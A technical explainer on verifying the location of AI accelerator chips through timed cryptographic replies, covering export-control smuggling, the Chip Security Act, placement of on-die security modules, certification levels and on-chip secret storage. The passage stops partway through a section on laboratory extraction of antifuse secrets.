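# On-Die Roots of Trust for AI Accelerators: Secret Storage, Physically Unclonable Functions and the Cryptography of Location Attestation

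## How a timed reply can show where a chip is

Location attestation is a way to check a computer chip's approximate location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a request over the internet and measures how long the chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The method matters mostly for accelerators, the chips built for AI computation (data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's H100, or Google's TPUs), because the United States restricts where companies may send them and has trouble finding out where they end up.

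The check works only if the reply came from the chip itself and not from another machine closer to the server. The chip therefore needs a secret that nobody can copy out of it, and a small protected circuit that computes with that secret. Engineers call such a circuit a root of trust because every other security claim about the chip depends on the circuit behaving correctly.

### Why governments want to know

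The US bars sales of its most advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers send many there anyway. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000, and a Financial Times investigation found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months.

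The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the export controls, is small, and it learns little from paperwork once a foreign reseller owns the goods. Inspectors can visit data centres, but visits are expensive and owners can stage what inspectors see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors say the scheme put non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, where inspectors expected to find machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

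### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The original text gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March 2026 that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

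By then the bill had become looser. Huizenga's (2026) version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives Commerce a year and makes "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" one of several options. Commerce could instead accept periodic on-site audits, or statements from a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips under control. Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million through 2031 to pay about ten extra staff.

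Under one clause of Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware (or a kill switch). So if Commerce chooses timed replies, they will probably have to come from security circuits the chips already contain.

As of early December 2026, the Act is not yet law, but it probably soon will be. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to the Act's inclusion in the defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the bill's final text. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed every such bill for half a century.

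The industry has objected throughout. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less worried. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, described the company's reaction in technical talks as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. However, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Eastland, the software can track where processors are. The commercial objection is harder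 to dismiss than the technical one. Foreign customers may distrust chips that report to Washington and buy from Huawei instead.

### Why time the reply, and not just ask the chip where it is?

The proposal to time AI chips' replies comes from Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Computer scientists had already worked on timing replies as a way to check that cloud companies kept customers' data in the promised country. Brass and Aarne asked whether the method would still be reliable for accelerators, whose owners may have much stronger reasons to cheat.

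GPS and internet (IP) addresses can also indicate where a chip is, but whoever controls the chip's surroundings can fake both. A GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres, but satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data centre. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment that imitates them for about $200. Databases match IP addresses to places, but a VPN or proxy makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Faking a short round-trip time would require sending a signal faster than light.

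### From a time to a distance

The landmark is the server at the known place, and the verifier is the party that decides whether to believe the chip. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable value that it uses only once, and starts its clock. The chip computes an answer that depends on the nonce and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the answer. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, T.

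Let d be the distance between landmark and chip, v the fastest speed at which a signal could have travelled, and t_min the shortest time in which the chip can possibly answer. The nonce needs at least d/v to arrive, the chip needs at least t_min, and the answer needs at least d/v to return. So

T ≥ 2d/v + t_min, which rearranges to **d ≤ v(T − t_min)/2**.

The chip is somewhere inside a circle of that radius around the landmark. If in doubt, the verifier should overestimate v and underestimate t_min, because the opposite errors shrink the circle and could leave the chip outside it. Setting t_min to zero is always safe, but it makes the circle larger. At the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, every millisecond the chip spends computing then adds 100 km to the radius. Brass and Aarne leave out t_min and write the formula with one-way times, which is equivalent.

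Brass and Aarne's case study uses real delays between data centres. The landmark is in Osaka and the chip is in Tokyo, about 400 km away. A one-way trip takes 4.665 ms on average, so T is 9.33 ms and the radius is 200 × 9.33 / 2 = 933 km. China is just outside that circle. Its nearest point, the eastern tip of Jilin province, is about 960 km from Osaka. Part of North Korea is inside, but Brass and Aarne discount it because the country has so little internet connectivity.

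Radio and laser links are faster than fibre. They carry signals at close to the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and a determined cheat might build one. If the verifier uses the vacuum speed, nobody can beat the limit, but the same reply from the same honest chip now gives a radius of 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier can no longer rule it out. If the verifier knew that no such chip could answer in under 0.5 ms, the radius would fall to about 1,325 km, which would exclude Shanghai but still not Jilin. Brass and Aarne tried the vacuum speed on real delays and expect that honest chips would often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time.

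More landmarks can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be inside all of their circles at once. The table adds two landmarks with invented but realistic times and sets t_min to zero throughout.

| Landmark | Chip | T | Radius at fibre speed | Radius at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Sendai | Tokyo | 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
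| Nagoya | Tokyo | 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Sendai and Nagoya are about 490 km apart. At fibre speed, their circles overlap in a lens roughly 400 km wide and 740 km long, with Tokyo inside it. The Osaka circle contains the whole lens, so it does not narrow the area further. Even at vacuum speed, the Sendai circle alone excludes all of China and the Korean peninsula. Having a landmark close to the chip matters more than having many landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports the same pattern for rented GPUs. Timing located one GPU to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but another only to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away.

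This gets difficult near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. To show that a chip is in Gdansk rather than Kaliningrad, a landmark right beside the chip must receive the complete answer within 1 ms if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or 0.67 ms if they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Both limits include computing time. The limits are much looser for most of the world. Brass and Aarne think several landmarks per continent would be enough for regions far from restricted countries, with one per major city in East Asia and parts of Eastern Europe, for a total of several dozen at most.

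### A slow reply proves nothing

Almost anything that happens to a message in transit delays it. Routers hold it in queues, and networks send it on detours. In one of Brass and Aarne's examples, a packet travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At fibre speed, the formula gives a radius of 35,600 km for a 356 ms round trip. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip over 200 ms cannot rule out any location.

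An owner can also add delay on purpose. This makes the circles larger, but the chip's true position stays inside every one of them, so a smuggler in Shanghai cannot use delay to prove that the chip is in Tokyo. He can only make the measurement useless, which looks the same as a bad connection. In the table's last row, the chip is in Shanghai, but a chip in Tokyo on a congested line could have produced the same 48 ms.

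The sensible rule is therefore to make the owner prove where the chip is. Brass and Aarne propose a hard time limit. If the chip takes longer than a set number of milliseconds to reply, the verifier treats its location as unproven and investigates. This works for checking whether a chip is outside a forbidden country, but much less well for finding a chip that could be anywhere.

If the owner has a motive to cheat, the cruder circles seem a better choice than treating delays as estimates of distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one approach based on such estimates, which uses each landmark's historical delays to find the likeliest position and might help near borders. But an owner can shift that position by adding delays. Brass and Aarne cite 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the apparent location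 by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

An owner can make replies faster by leasing dark fibre (unused optical cable), which avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is little to anyone running a smuggled cluster. They treat this as a serious threat, and it is one to any scheme that assumes ordinary internet delays. The formula still holds, though, because light in a private cable also covers only 200 km per millisecond. It fails if someone takes over a landmark, because a corrupted server can report any time. In work by Jiang and colleagues that Brass and Aarne cite, control of a third of the landmarks shifted the result by about 700 km, which is a good reason not to put landmarks in the country under suspicion.

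### What has happened since 2024

Brass and Aarne concluded that a software-only scheme was feasible on existing chips and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Developers have since built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. According to Transformer, the prototype's landmarks ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, so an operator may not need to buy dedicated servers. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location verification based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it will first appear on Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

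Cost estimates have gone up. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for firmware, the software built into the chip, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The annual figure matches the 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each that Transformer attributes to IAPS. This is still trivial compared with chip makers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a chip in a crate can't answer, however many servers there are. The method therefore can't locate chips between export and installation, so the verifier needs a register of which chips exist and where each should turn up.

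Brass and Aarne left most of the cryptography unspecified, including which keys the chip should use and where it should store them, and the rest of the scheme depends on those choices.

### Timing without identity locates the wrong device

Suppose an owner registers an accelerator in Tokyo, ships it to Shanghai, and leaves a cheap computer in the Tokyo rack. If the computer can produce the answer that the accelerator would have given, the Osaka landmark measures 9.33 ms, which gives a 933 km circle. The measurement is correct, but it locates the cheap computer rather than the accelerator.

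Forwarding the nonce to Shanghai would not help the owner, because the round trip would delay the reply, so the computer in Tokyo has to answer by itself. A printed serial number can't prevent this, since anyone who has read it can repeat it. The chip has to prove that it holds a secret without revealing it.

That something is a key, a long random number without which a particular cryptographic computation is impossible in practice. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, far too many to guess. In message authentication, the chip combines its key with the nonce to produce a short tag, which it sends as its answer. A verifier who holds the same key recomputes the tag and compares the two. The most common method, HMAC, uses a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fixed-length value. Nobody can work back from the value to the message or find two messages with the same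 value. Alternatively, the chip can answer with a digital signature, which it makes with a private key that it alone holds and anyone can check with the matching public key.

The decoy's owner now has two options, the first of which is to learn the nonces ahead of time. If the nonces were predictable, the accelerator in Shanghai could compute next week's answers today and send them to Tokyo for the decoy to replay. So the landmark needs a good source of random numbers. The chip needs one too if it generates its own secret keys or uses one of the several common signature schemes that reveal the private key when a random value repeats.

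An attacker can also steal the key. If a chip used a single secret for everything, it would have to share that secret with every landmark that checks its tags, and a thief who broke into one landmark could impersonate the chip to all the others. A key derivation function avoids this by turning one device secret, unique to the chip, into many independent keys. Each landmark gets its own key, so a key stolen from one is useless at the others.

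The device secret must survive power cuts and never leave the chip. Manufacturers can write it into fuses, which are on-chip memory bits that can be set only once and keep their value without power. They can also use a physically unclonable function, which derives the secret from tiny manufacturing differences. Ordinary software on the machine must not be able to read the secret, because the owner controls that software. The chip therefore needs an isolated security module that takes in a nonce and outputs only a tag. This module must be on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator's computing circuits. If it were a separate part on the circuit board, the owner could unsolder it and leave it in Tokyo while moving the accelerator elsewhere.

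## Where to put the security module and how strong it must be

A timed reply locates whatever holds the key, so anyone specifying a security module has to decide first where to put it and then how hard it must be to break open.

### Four places to put it

The accelerator die is the safest place for the security module, because nobody can cut a working accelerator away from a module on the same silicon. The module's reply to a location check therefore shows where the computing happens, though not where the user is, who may be renting the chip from another country. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two further benefits. Attackers find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the chip, and smugglers can't easily divert accelerators before the module is fitted, because the factory makes both at once.

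The largest accelerators now combine several dies in one package. A module on one die locates only that die, but separating it from its neighbours without ruining them would be far harder than unsoldering a part from a circuit board.

The drawback is that new circuits would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Newer chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. New firmware would be quicker wherever a die already has a suitable processor. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU.

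A separate security chip on the board could arrive sooner, and some Nvidia boards already carry one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest adding a second processor alongside existing accelerators to report their location. Petrie and Aarne list places where one might fit, including a spare expansion slot, the network card and a plug-in module that manages the server. A chip in any of these places would be easy to install and therefore easy to remove. Someone could then move the accelerator elsewhere undetected, because the reply to a location check shows only where the security chip is.

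The obvious fix is to make the security chip and the accelerator authenticate each other and refuse to operate with any other part. Comparing serial numbers isn't enough, because a decoy can report the same number. The accelerator has to prove its identity with a secret on its own die. The security chip must also time that proof, or the owner could put one part in Tokyo and the other in Shanghai and connect them over the internet. This design therefore needs everything the on-die design needs, plus a separate security chip.

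Using the security hardware already in the accelerator's host server is cheaper still. Most servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys and signs a record of the software the server started. Many server CPUs also offer an enclave, a protected area that the machine's other software can't read. With a software update, either could answer a landmark. But the reply locates only the server. Technicians can remove the accelerators from most servers, and the TPM will answer just as quickly without them.

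Some current work on location standards takes the host-based route. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a scheme in which the host takes a location from a separate sensor, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile-network modem. The TPM then signs the location together with the record of the host's software and a fresh nonce. The signature shows that nobody changed the reading after it was signed, but not that the reading was true.

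The draft lists the origin of sensor data as a "fundamental limitation". An earlier version, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), assumed that a separate management system would keep the sensor trustworthy. It left timed proximity checks, and attacks that relay messages between locations, to later work. It also allowed a few hosts with sensors to attest to a whole cluster's location. This is reasonable for a bank that wants to show its regulator that customer data stays in India, but a poor fit for detecting smuggling, where the host's owner is the one lying. The IETF has not endorsed either version, and the current one expires on 15 December 2026 unless renewed.

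### Sealing the whole board in a box

The fourth option is an enclosure around the board. Petrie and Aarne propose one as part of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a system in which a small trusted processor checks what an accelerator is doing. The enclosure stops the owner from tampering with the processor or the accelerator.

One design runs a long, winding conductor through the walls of the box. Sensors measure its capacitance or resistance, which changes if someone drills through. The box then erases its keys or destroys the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors into it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Another design derives the key from the electrical properties of the wall, so a damaged wall produces the wrong key and the box needs no battery. But deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks in progress.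 Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining the two designs.

The reply gives the location of everything in the box while the seal is intact. An enclosure therefore does roughly what a shared die does, except that separating the security module from the accelerator is destructive rather than impossible. It also depends on somebody having sealed the right accelerator inside, because a dishonest installer could substitute a cheap computer.

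Accelerators are hard to seal inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure's wall must either be thin enough to fit between the chip and its cooler or let air or liquid through. Accelerators also need repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If each of 16,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century, the data centre would have about three a week. Few operators would accept that rate if every alarm destroyed an accelerator.

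The table compares the four placements. The time and staffing figures come from Petrie and Aarne (April 2025). Their figure of 2 to 4 years is for a complete FlexHEG system, which does much more than prove location.

| Placement | What the reply locates | What the owner could move away | Soonest deployment | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | The compute circuits | Nothing that computes | 1–4 years for new circuits, sooner if firmware is enough | 10–40 person-years to design an open module, then little per chip |
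| Separate chip on the board | The security chip | The accelerator | 2–4 years or less | An extra part for every board, and someone to fit it |
| Host TPM or CPU enclave | The server | Every accelerator in the server | Soon, by software update | Software only |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | The contents of the box | Nothing, unless someone defeats the seal | 1–3 years for a version that only shows tampering, probably longer for one that reacts | 2–10 person-years for the simpler version, plus cooling, repairs and false alarms |

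For new accelerators, the security module clearly belongs on the die. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could shorten the work. An enclosure makes sense as a second layer, or for existing chips if the stakes justify the trouble. The other two placements can help an honest owner keep track of its chips, but they can't catch a dishonest owner.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) make the same choice for a different purpose in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI companies' models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. They require each accelerator to have a dedicated cryptographic key store that the host can't access. An identity key that the factory embeds, for instance in fuses, lets the accelerator prove which chip it is without relying on the host. They note that current products fall short. Some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell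 depend on a CPU enclave, and vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist.

Thiergart and colleagues also want tamper protection for the compute cores, because model weights are unencrypted there while the chip is working. Location attestation is less demanding because it only has to protect one small secret, not the weights.

### When the owner is the attacker

In another respect, location attestation is harder than protecting models. An AI company can protect its own models by putting guards, cameras and locked doors around its accelerators. If the owner is a smuggler, these measures don't help because the attacker controls them.

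Most security hardware protects its owner from outsiders. Pay-television cards are one exception, because customers could profit from copying them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that much of the research on such attacks concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. Accelerators draw hundreds of watts and run at gigahertz speeds, and researchers have done little testing of the usual protections at that scale.

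An owner can work on a chip without interruption. He can open the package, disturb the power supply at a chosen instant, and practise on as many chips as he can afford to ruin. He can also rent or buy the microscopes and ion beams that chip makers use to investigate faults, and these are getting cheaper.

The smuggler has two constraints that a spy lacks. First, his time is limited, because an accelerator loses much of its value within a few years. A key that takes two years to extract is of little use to him. Second, he needs the accelerator to work afterwards. A spy can destroy a chip to get its key, but a smuggler who does so gets only the identity of an accelerator that no longer exists. This protection disappears if many chips share a key, because he can then destroy one chip and impersonate the rest.

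The cost of attacking each additional chip matters most. Suppose a smuggler spends $5 million on a laboratory and then $2,000 on each extraction. Attacking one chip costs him about $5 million, but if he attacks 10,000, the average falls to $2,500. Advanced accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so $2,500 would not deter him. A specification should therefore require attacks to remain slow and expensive even after someone has worked out how to do them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

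### How determined is the attacker?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses three grades of adversary from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. Covert adversaries will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. Open adversaries will spend very large sums and don't care if they are discovered.

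The grades require different defences. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that shows damage, deters covert adversaries because an inspector might notice the damage. Open adversaries will break the seal anyway, so the module needs tamper resistance, which makes an attack expensive, or a tamper response, such as erasing its keys.

A smuggler falls between the last two grades. He is covert about the chip's location, because he wants the verifier to go on believing that it is in Tokyo. But he doesn't need to hide physical tampering, because the chip is actually in Shanghai, where no American inspector will ever see it. Tamper evidence on the accelerator is therefore almost useless unless inspectors also visit Tokyo and ask to see the chip. A specification meant to catch smuggling should assume an adversary who is open about tampering with the silicon.

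### What a security certificate shows

Buyers rarely test security hardware themselves. They rely on certificates, mostly under FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Laboratories check a product against the requirements for one of four levels. On physical security, Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts. Level 2 adds coatings or seals that reveal tampering. Level 3 requires a hard coating or a strong enclosure, and a product with a removable cover must erase its keys when someone opens it. At Level 4, a product made of several chips needs an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once.

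Most commercial modules that keep keys for banks and websites reach Level 3. Petrie and Aarne found only four Level 4 devices, which IBM and Private Machines sell. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

An on-die module is part of a single chip, and Level 4 demands less of single chips. It requires a hard coating that an attacker probably can't remove without ruining the chip, but not an envelope that reacts to tampering. A thick coating would also make cooling difficult, since an accelerator's cooler has to sit very close to the silicon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests adapting the FIPS requirements to AI hardware, with additions for high-performance chips and for side channels (leaks through power use, timing or radio emissions).

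Common Criteria is an international scheme in which evaluators try to break a product and score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. In the general scoring table, an attack gets 10 points if it takes three months, 8 if it needs a team with several kinds of expert, and 7 if it needs custom-built equipment. It gets no points for using public knowledge or for having unlimited access to the device. An attack with all these features totals 25 points, which is rated "beyond high". A product can therefore get the top rating for resistance even if it is vulnerable to this attack, which a smuggler with 10,000 accelerators could easily afford.

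Evaluators use a stricter table for smart cards and similar chips. It scores devising an attack separately from repeating it. This suits the smuggling problem much better, so a specification should require the stricter table.

Vendors often advertise the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7 and mainly reflects how thoroughly the evaluators examined the design and its documentation. A separate rating, AVA_VAN, covers resistance to attack and runs from 1 to 5. A product with EAL4 and AVA_VAN.5 has been tested against tougher attacks than one with a standard EAL5, which includes only AVA_VAN.4.

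The assumptions behind a certificate can matter more than the rating. EN 419 221-5, a widely used set of Common Criteria requirements for key-keeping modules, includes AVA_VAN.5 but assumes that only authorised administrators can physically access the module. That assumption doesn't keep a smuggler out, because the smuggler would be the accelerator's authorised administrator.

Neither scheme uses the three grades of adversary, so matching them is a matter of judgement. The following seems reasonable.

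| Adversary | Example | FIPS 140-3 physical security | Common Criteria attack potential to resist | What the certificates leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | A cloud company that might misreport a few chips | Level 2 | Basic or enhanced-basic (AVA_VAN.2 or 3) | Whether the owner's records are accurate |
| Covertly adversarial | A reseller that still expects inspections | Level 3 | High (AVA_VAN.5) | Whether inspectors will look, and what they will look at |
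| Openly adversarial | A state, or a buyer whom inspectors can't reach | Level 4 at least | High at least, on the smart-card table | Attacks with a state's budget, and the cost of repeating them on thousands of chips |

No certificate in the table shows that the module is attached to an accelerator. An owner could move the accelerator and leave even a Level 4 module behind in Tokyo as a decoy. The specification therefore has to require attachment separately, along with everything else the verifier depends on. The last table lists these requirements for the case where an owner has moved an accelerator from Tokyo to Shanghai.

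| Function | Property it must have | What the verifier would wrongly believe if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the compute circuits | The module is on the same die and the owner can't separate them | The accelerator is in Tokyo, when only its security module is |
| Storage of the device secret | The secret survives power cuts, and neither software nor an affordable physical attack can copy it | A cheap computer in Tokyo is the accelerator |
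| Registration | Each chip has its own secret, and a trusted record links it to that chip | A decoy that the owner registered under the accelerator's serial number is the accelerator |
| Key derivation | A key for one landmark reveals neither the device secret nor any other key | The chip answered, when the answer came from someone who had robbed another landmark |
| Message authentication | Nobody without the key can make a valid tag for a new nonce, however many old tags they have seen | Any computer that answers quickly enough is the accelerator |
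| Random numbers on the chip | The owner can't predict or influence them, even by changing the temperature or voltage | Only the chip knows its private key, when the owner has worked it out |
| Nonces from the landmark | Nobody can predict them, and they never repeat | The chip answered just now, when a decoy replayed an answer from last week |
| Firmware checking | The module runs only code that the manufacturer has signed, and refuses old versions with known flaws | The module is guarding its secret, when the owner's code is copying it out |
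| Response time | The module can never answer faster than the minimum time that the verifier subtracts | The chip is inside a circle that is in fact too small to contain it |

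## Storing the device secret and registering the chip

The device secret may be only 256 bits long, but it is hard to store because it needs permanent memory on the accelerator's own die, and manufacturers can build only a few kinds there.

### Four kinds of memory

An electrical fuse is a tiny conductor that a strong current can permanently damage. In one common type, the current moves the conductor's metallic coating to one end, which raises the resistance from about 150 ohms to more than 3,000. The chip reads a blown fuse as 1 and an intact one as 0. Fuses need no extra manufacturing steps, but a laboratory can read them by stripping away the layers above and examining the fuses with an electron microscope.

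Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage punches a conducting path through it. The insulating layer can be as thin as a nanometre, so an ordinary electron microscope can't show the damage. A more powerful type can, but technicians must cut out a separate sample for every bit or small group of neighbouring bits. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) estimate that imaging a 256-bit key this way would cost over half a million dollars. Vendors have for years cited such difficulties when selling antifuses as high-security memory.

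Flash memory stores each bit as trapped charge and, unlike fuses, lets the chip rewrite it, which would be useful for counters and ownership records. But flash needs many extra manufacturing steps that have become uneconomic on newer processes. (Chip makers name each process by a length in nanometres, and smaller means newer.) Nenni (2025), in *Memory Matters*, reports that flash is no longer a good fit at 28 nm and below, while *Altermagnetic spintronics* (2025) describes it as prohibitively costly below about 20 nm. Leading accelerators are made on 5 to 3 nm processes. Magnetic and resistive memories may eventually replace flash, but according to Nenni, chip makers are only now bringing them to 10 to 12 nm processes.

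Battery-backed memory is ordinary working memory with a battery that preserves its contents when the main power is off. Its great advantage is that a tamper sensor can wipe it almost at once. However, transistors made on advanced processes leak enough current to drain the battery, which would erase the accelerator's identity.

| Memory | Keeps the secret without power? | Practical on a leading-edge die? | Can a laboratory read it? | Can the chip erase it? |
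|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fuses | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an electron microscope | Only by blowing the remaining fuses |
| Antifuses | Yes | Yes, down to 3 nm | Not with an ordinary electron microscope, but an ion beam has worked at 40 nm | Only by blowing the remaining antifuses |
| Embedded flash | Yes | No | Yes, with an electron microscope | Yes |
| Battery-backed memory | No, it needs the battery | Hardly, because of leakage | Yes, with a laser | Yes, very quickly |

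The choice for an accelerator is therefore between fuses and antifuses. Antifuses are harder to read, and they are available. TSMC's *Memory* page describes a 16-kilobit antifuse memory on a 5 nm process that keeps its data for 10 years at 125°C. eMemory (2025) announced that its write-once memory had qualified on one of TSMC's 3 nm processes. Sixteen kilobits can hold 64 secrets of 256 bits each, so a chip could have plenty of spares.

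### Keeping the owner away from the secret

Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to assume that any memory is safe from an attacker. Memory is easy to find on a die because its cells form a regular grid. They therefore suggest encrypting its contents and building the decryption circuit from ordinary logic, where an attacker would have to find it among millions of similar-looking gates. The open Caliptra design also keeps its device secret encrypted in fuses.

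Encrypting the device secret requires another key, and if the designers build that key into the wiring, every chip of the same design has the same one. An attacker may need months to find it, but it would then work on all of them. A physically unclonable function could give each chip a different encryption key.

The decrypted secret should then go straight to the circuit that computes with it, along wires that no processor can read. Firmware, including the security module's own, can request a tag from that circuit but can't read the secret. The derived keys need the same protection, because the key for one landmark is enough to fool that landmark. A firmware bug may then do little harm. An owner in Shanghai who exploited it could perhaps request as many tags as he liked, but the decoy in Tokyo needs tags for nonces that the landmark hasn't sent yet.

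The factory has to restrict writing to the secret's fuses as well as reading them, because an owner who could blow more of them might learn the secret's bits from how the chip's responses changed.

Once the module has derived its working keys at start-up, it should lock the fuses until the next restart and wipe any temporary copies of the secret. The secret is then exposed only briefly after power-on, but the owner can repeat that exposure as often as they like by cycling the power.

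Debug ports can expose the device secret despite these protections. Engineers use the ports to pause a chip's processors and read its registers (small stores for data in use). The factory can blow a fuse to close the ports after testing, but manufacturers like to keep access so they can diagnose failures. A reasonable compromise is a port that opens only for a request the manufacturer has signed, and only after the hardware has cut off access to the secret.

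The last protection is to erase the secret when sensors detect signs of tampering, such as an abnormal voltage or a flash of light. Erasing fuses means blowing all the bits that are still intact, which takes time and power, so it can't stop someone who takes the chip apart with the power off. Battery-backed memory can be erased even then, but *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) warns that traces of the data may linger long enough for an attacker to copy them.

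For location attestation, erasing the secret is a much milder response than destroying the accelerator. After a false alarm, an honest owner still has a working accelerator and only needs to register a new secret. In the earlier example of 16,000 accelerators, this would happen about three times a week, which would be annoying but probably bearable. A smuggler who triggers the erasure loses the secret he needed for his decoy.

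### Why the chip also needs a counter

Old firmware versions still have valid manufacturer signatures, so checking the signature doesn't keep out versions with known flaws. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that leaks the landmark keys, and version 8 fixes it. An owner who wants the keys can reinstall version 7. To prevent this, the chip must store a record that version 7 is no longer allowed, and the owner must not be able to erase or change that record.

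Fuses suit a counter that must never go down, because nobody can unblow them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests burning one fuse for each increase. A counter with 64 fuses would last 16 years at four increases a year, and the manufacturer could make it last longer by increasing it only for security fixes. Designers also have to allow for an owner who cuts the power just as the counter is changing.

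A patch can't take back keys that the owner has already copied, so the chip needs new keys after each fix. One standard, DICE, makes the keys depend on the firmware, so they change when the firmware is patched.

Some other protected values don't need to be secret, as long as the owner can't change them. The most important is the public key (or its hash) that the module uses to check firmware. If the owner could substitute his own key, the module would accept any firmware he wrote. Others record whether the chip's debug port is closed and whether the manufacturer has retired the chip.

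Larger records can go in a separate flash chip on the board if the security module encrypts and authenticates them. The owner could still save an old copy and restore it later. If each record includes the current value of a counter on the die, the module will detect that the restored copy is out of date.

### What laboratories have extracted

Zonenberg and colleagues found a much cheaper way to read antifuses than imaging the damage. They exposed the memory of a 40 nm microcontroller (a small, cheap processor) and scanned it with a beam of ions. Charge drains away through a blown antifuse but builds up around an intact one, so the two look different in the scan.

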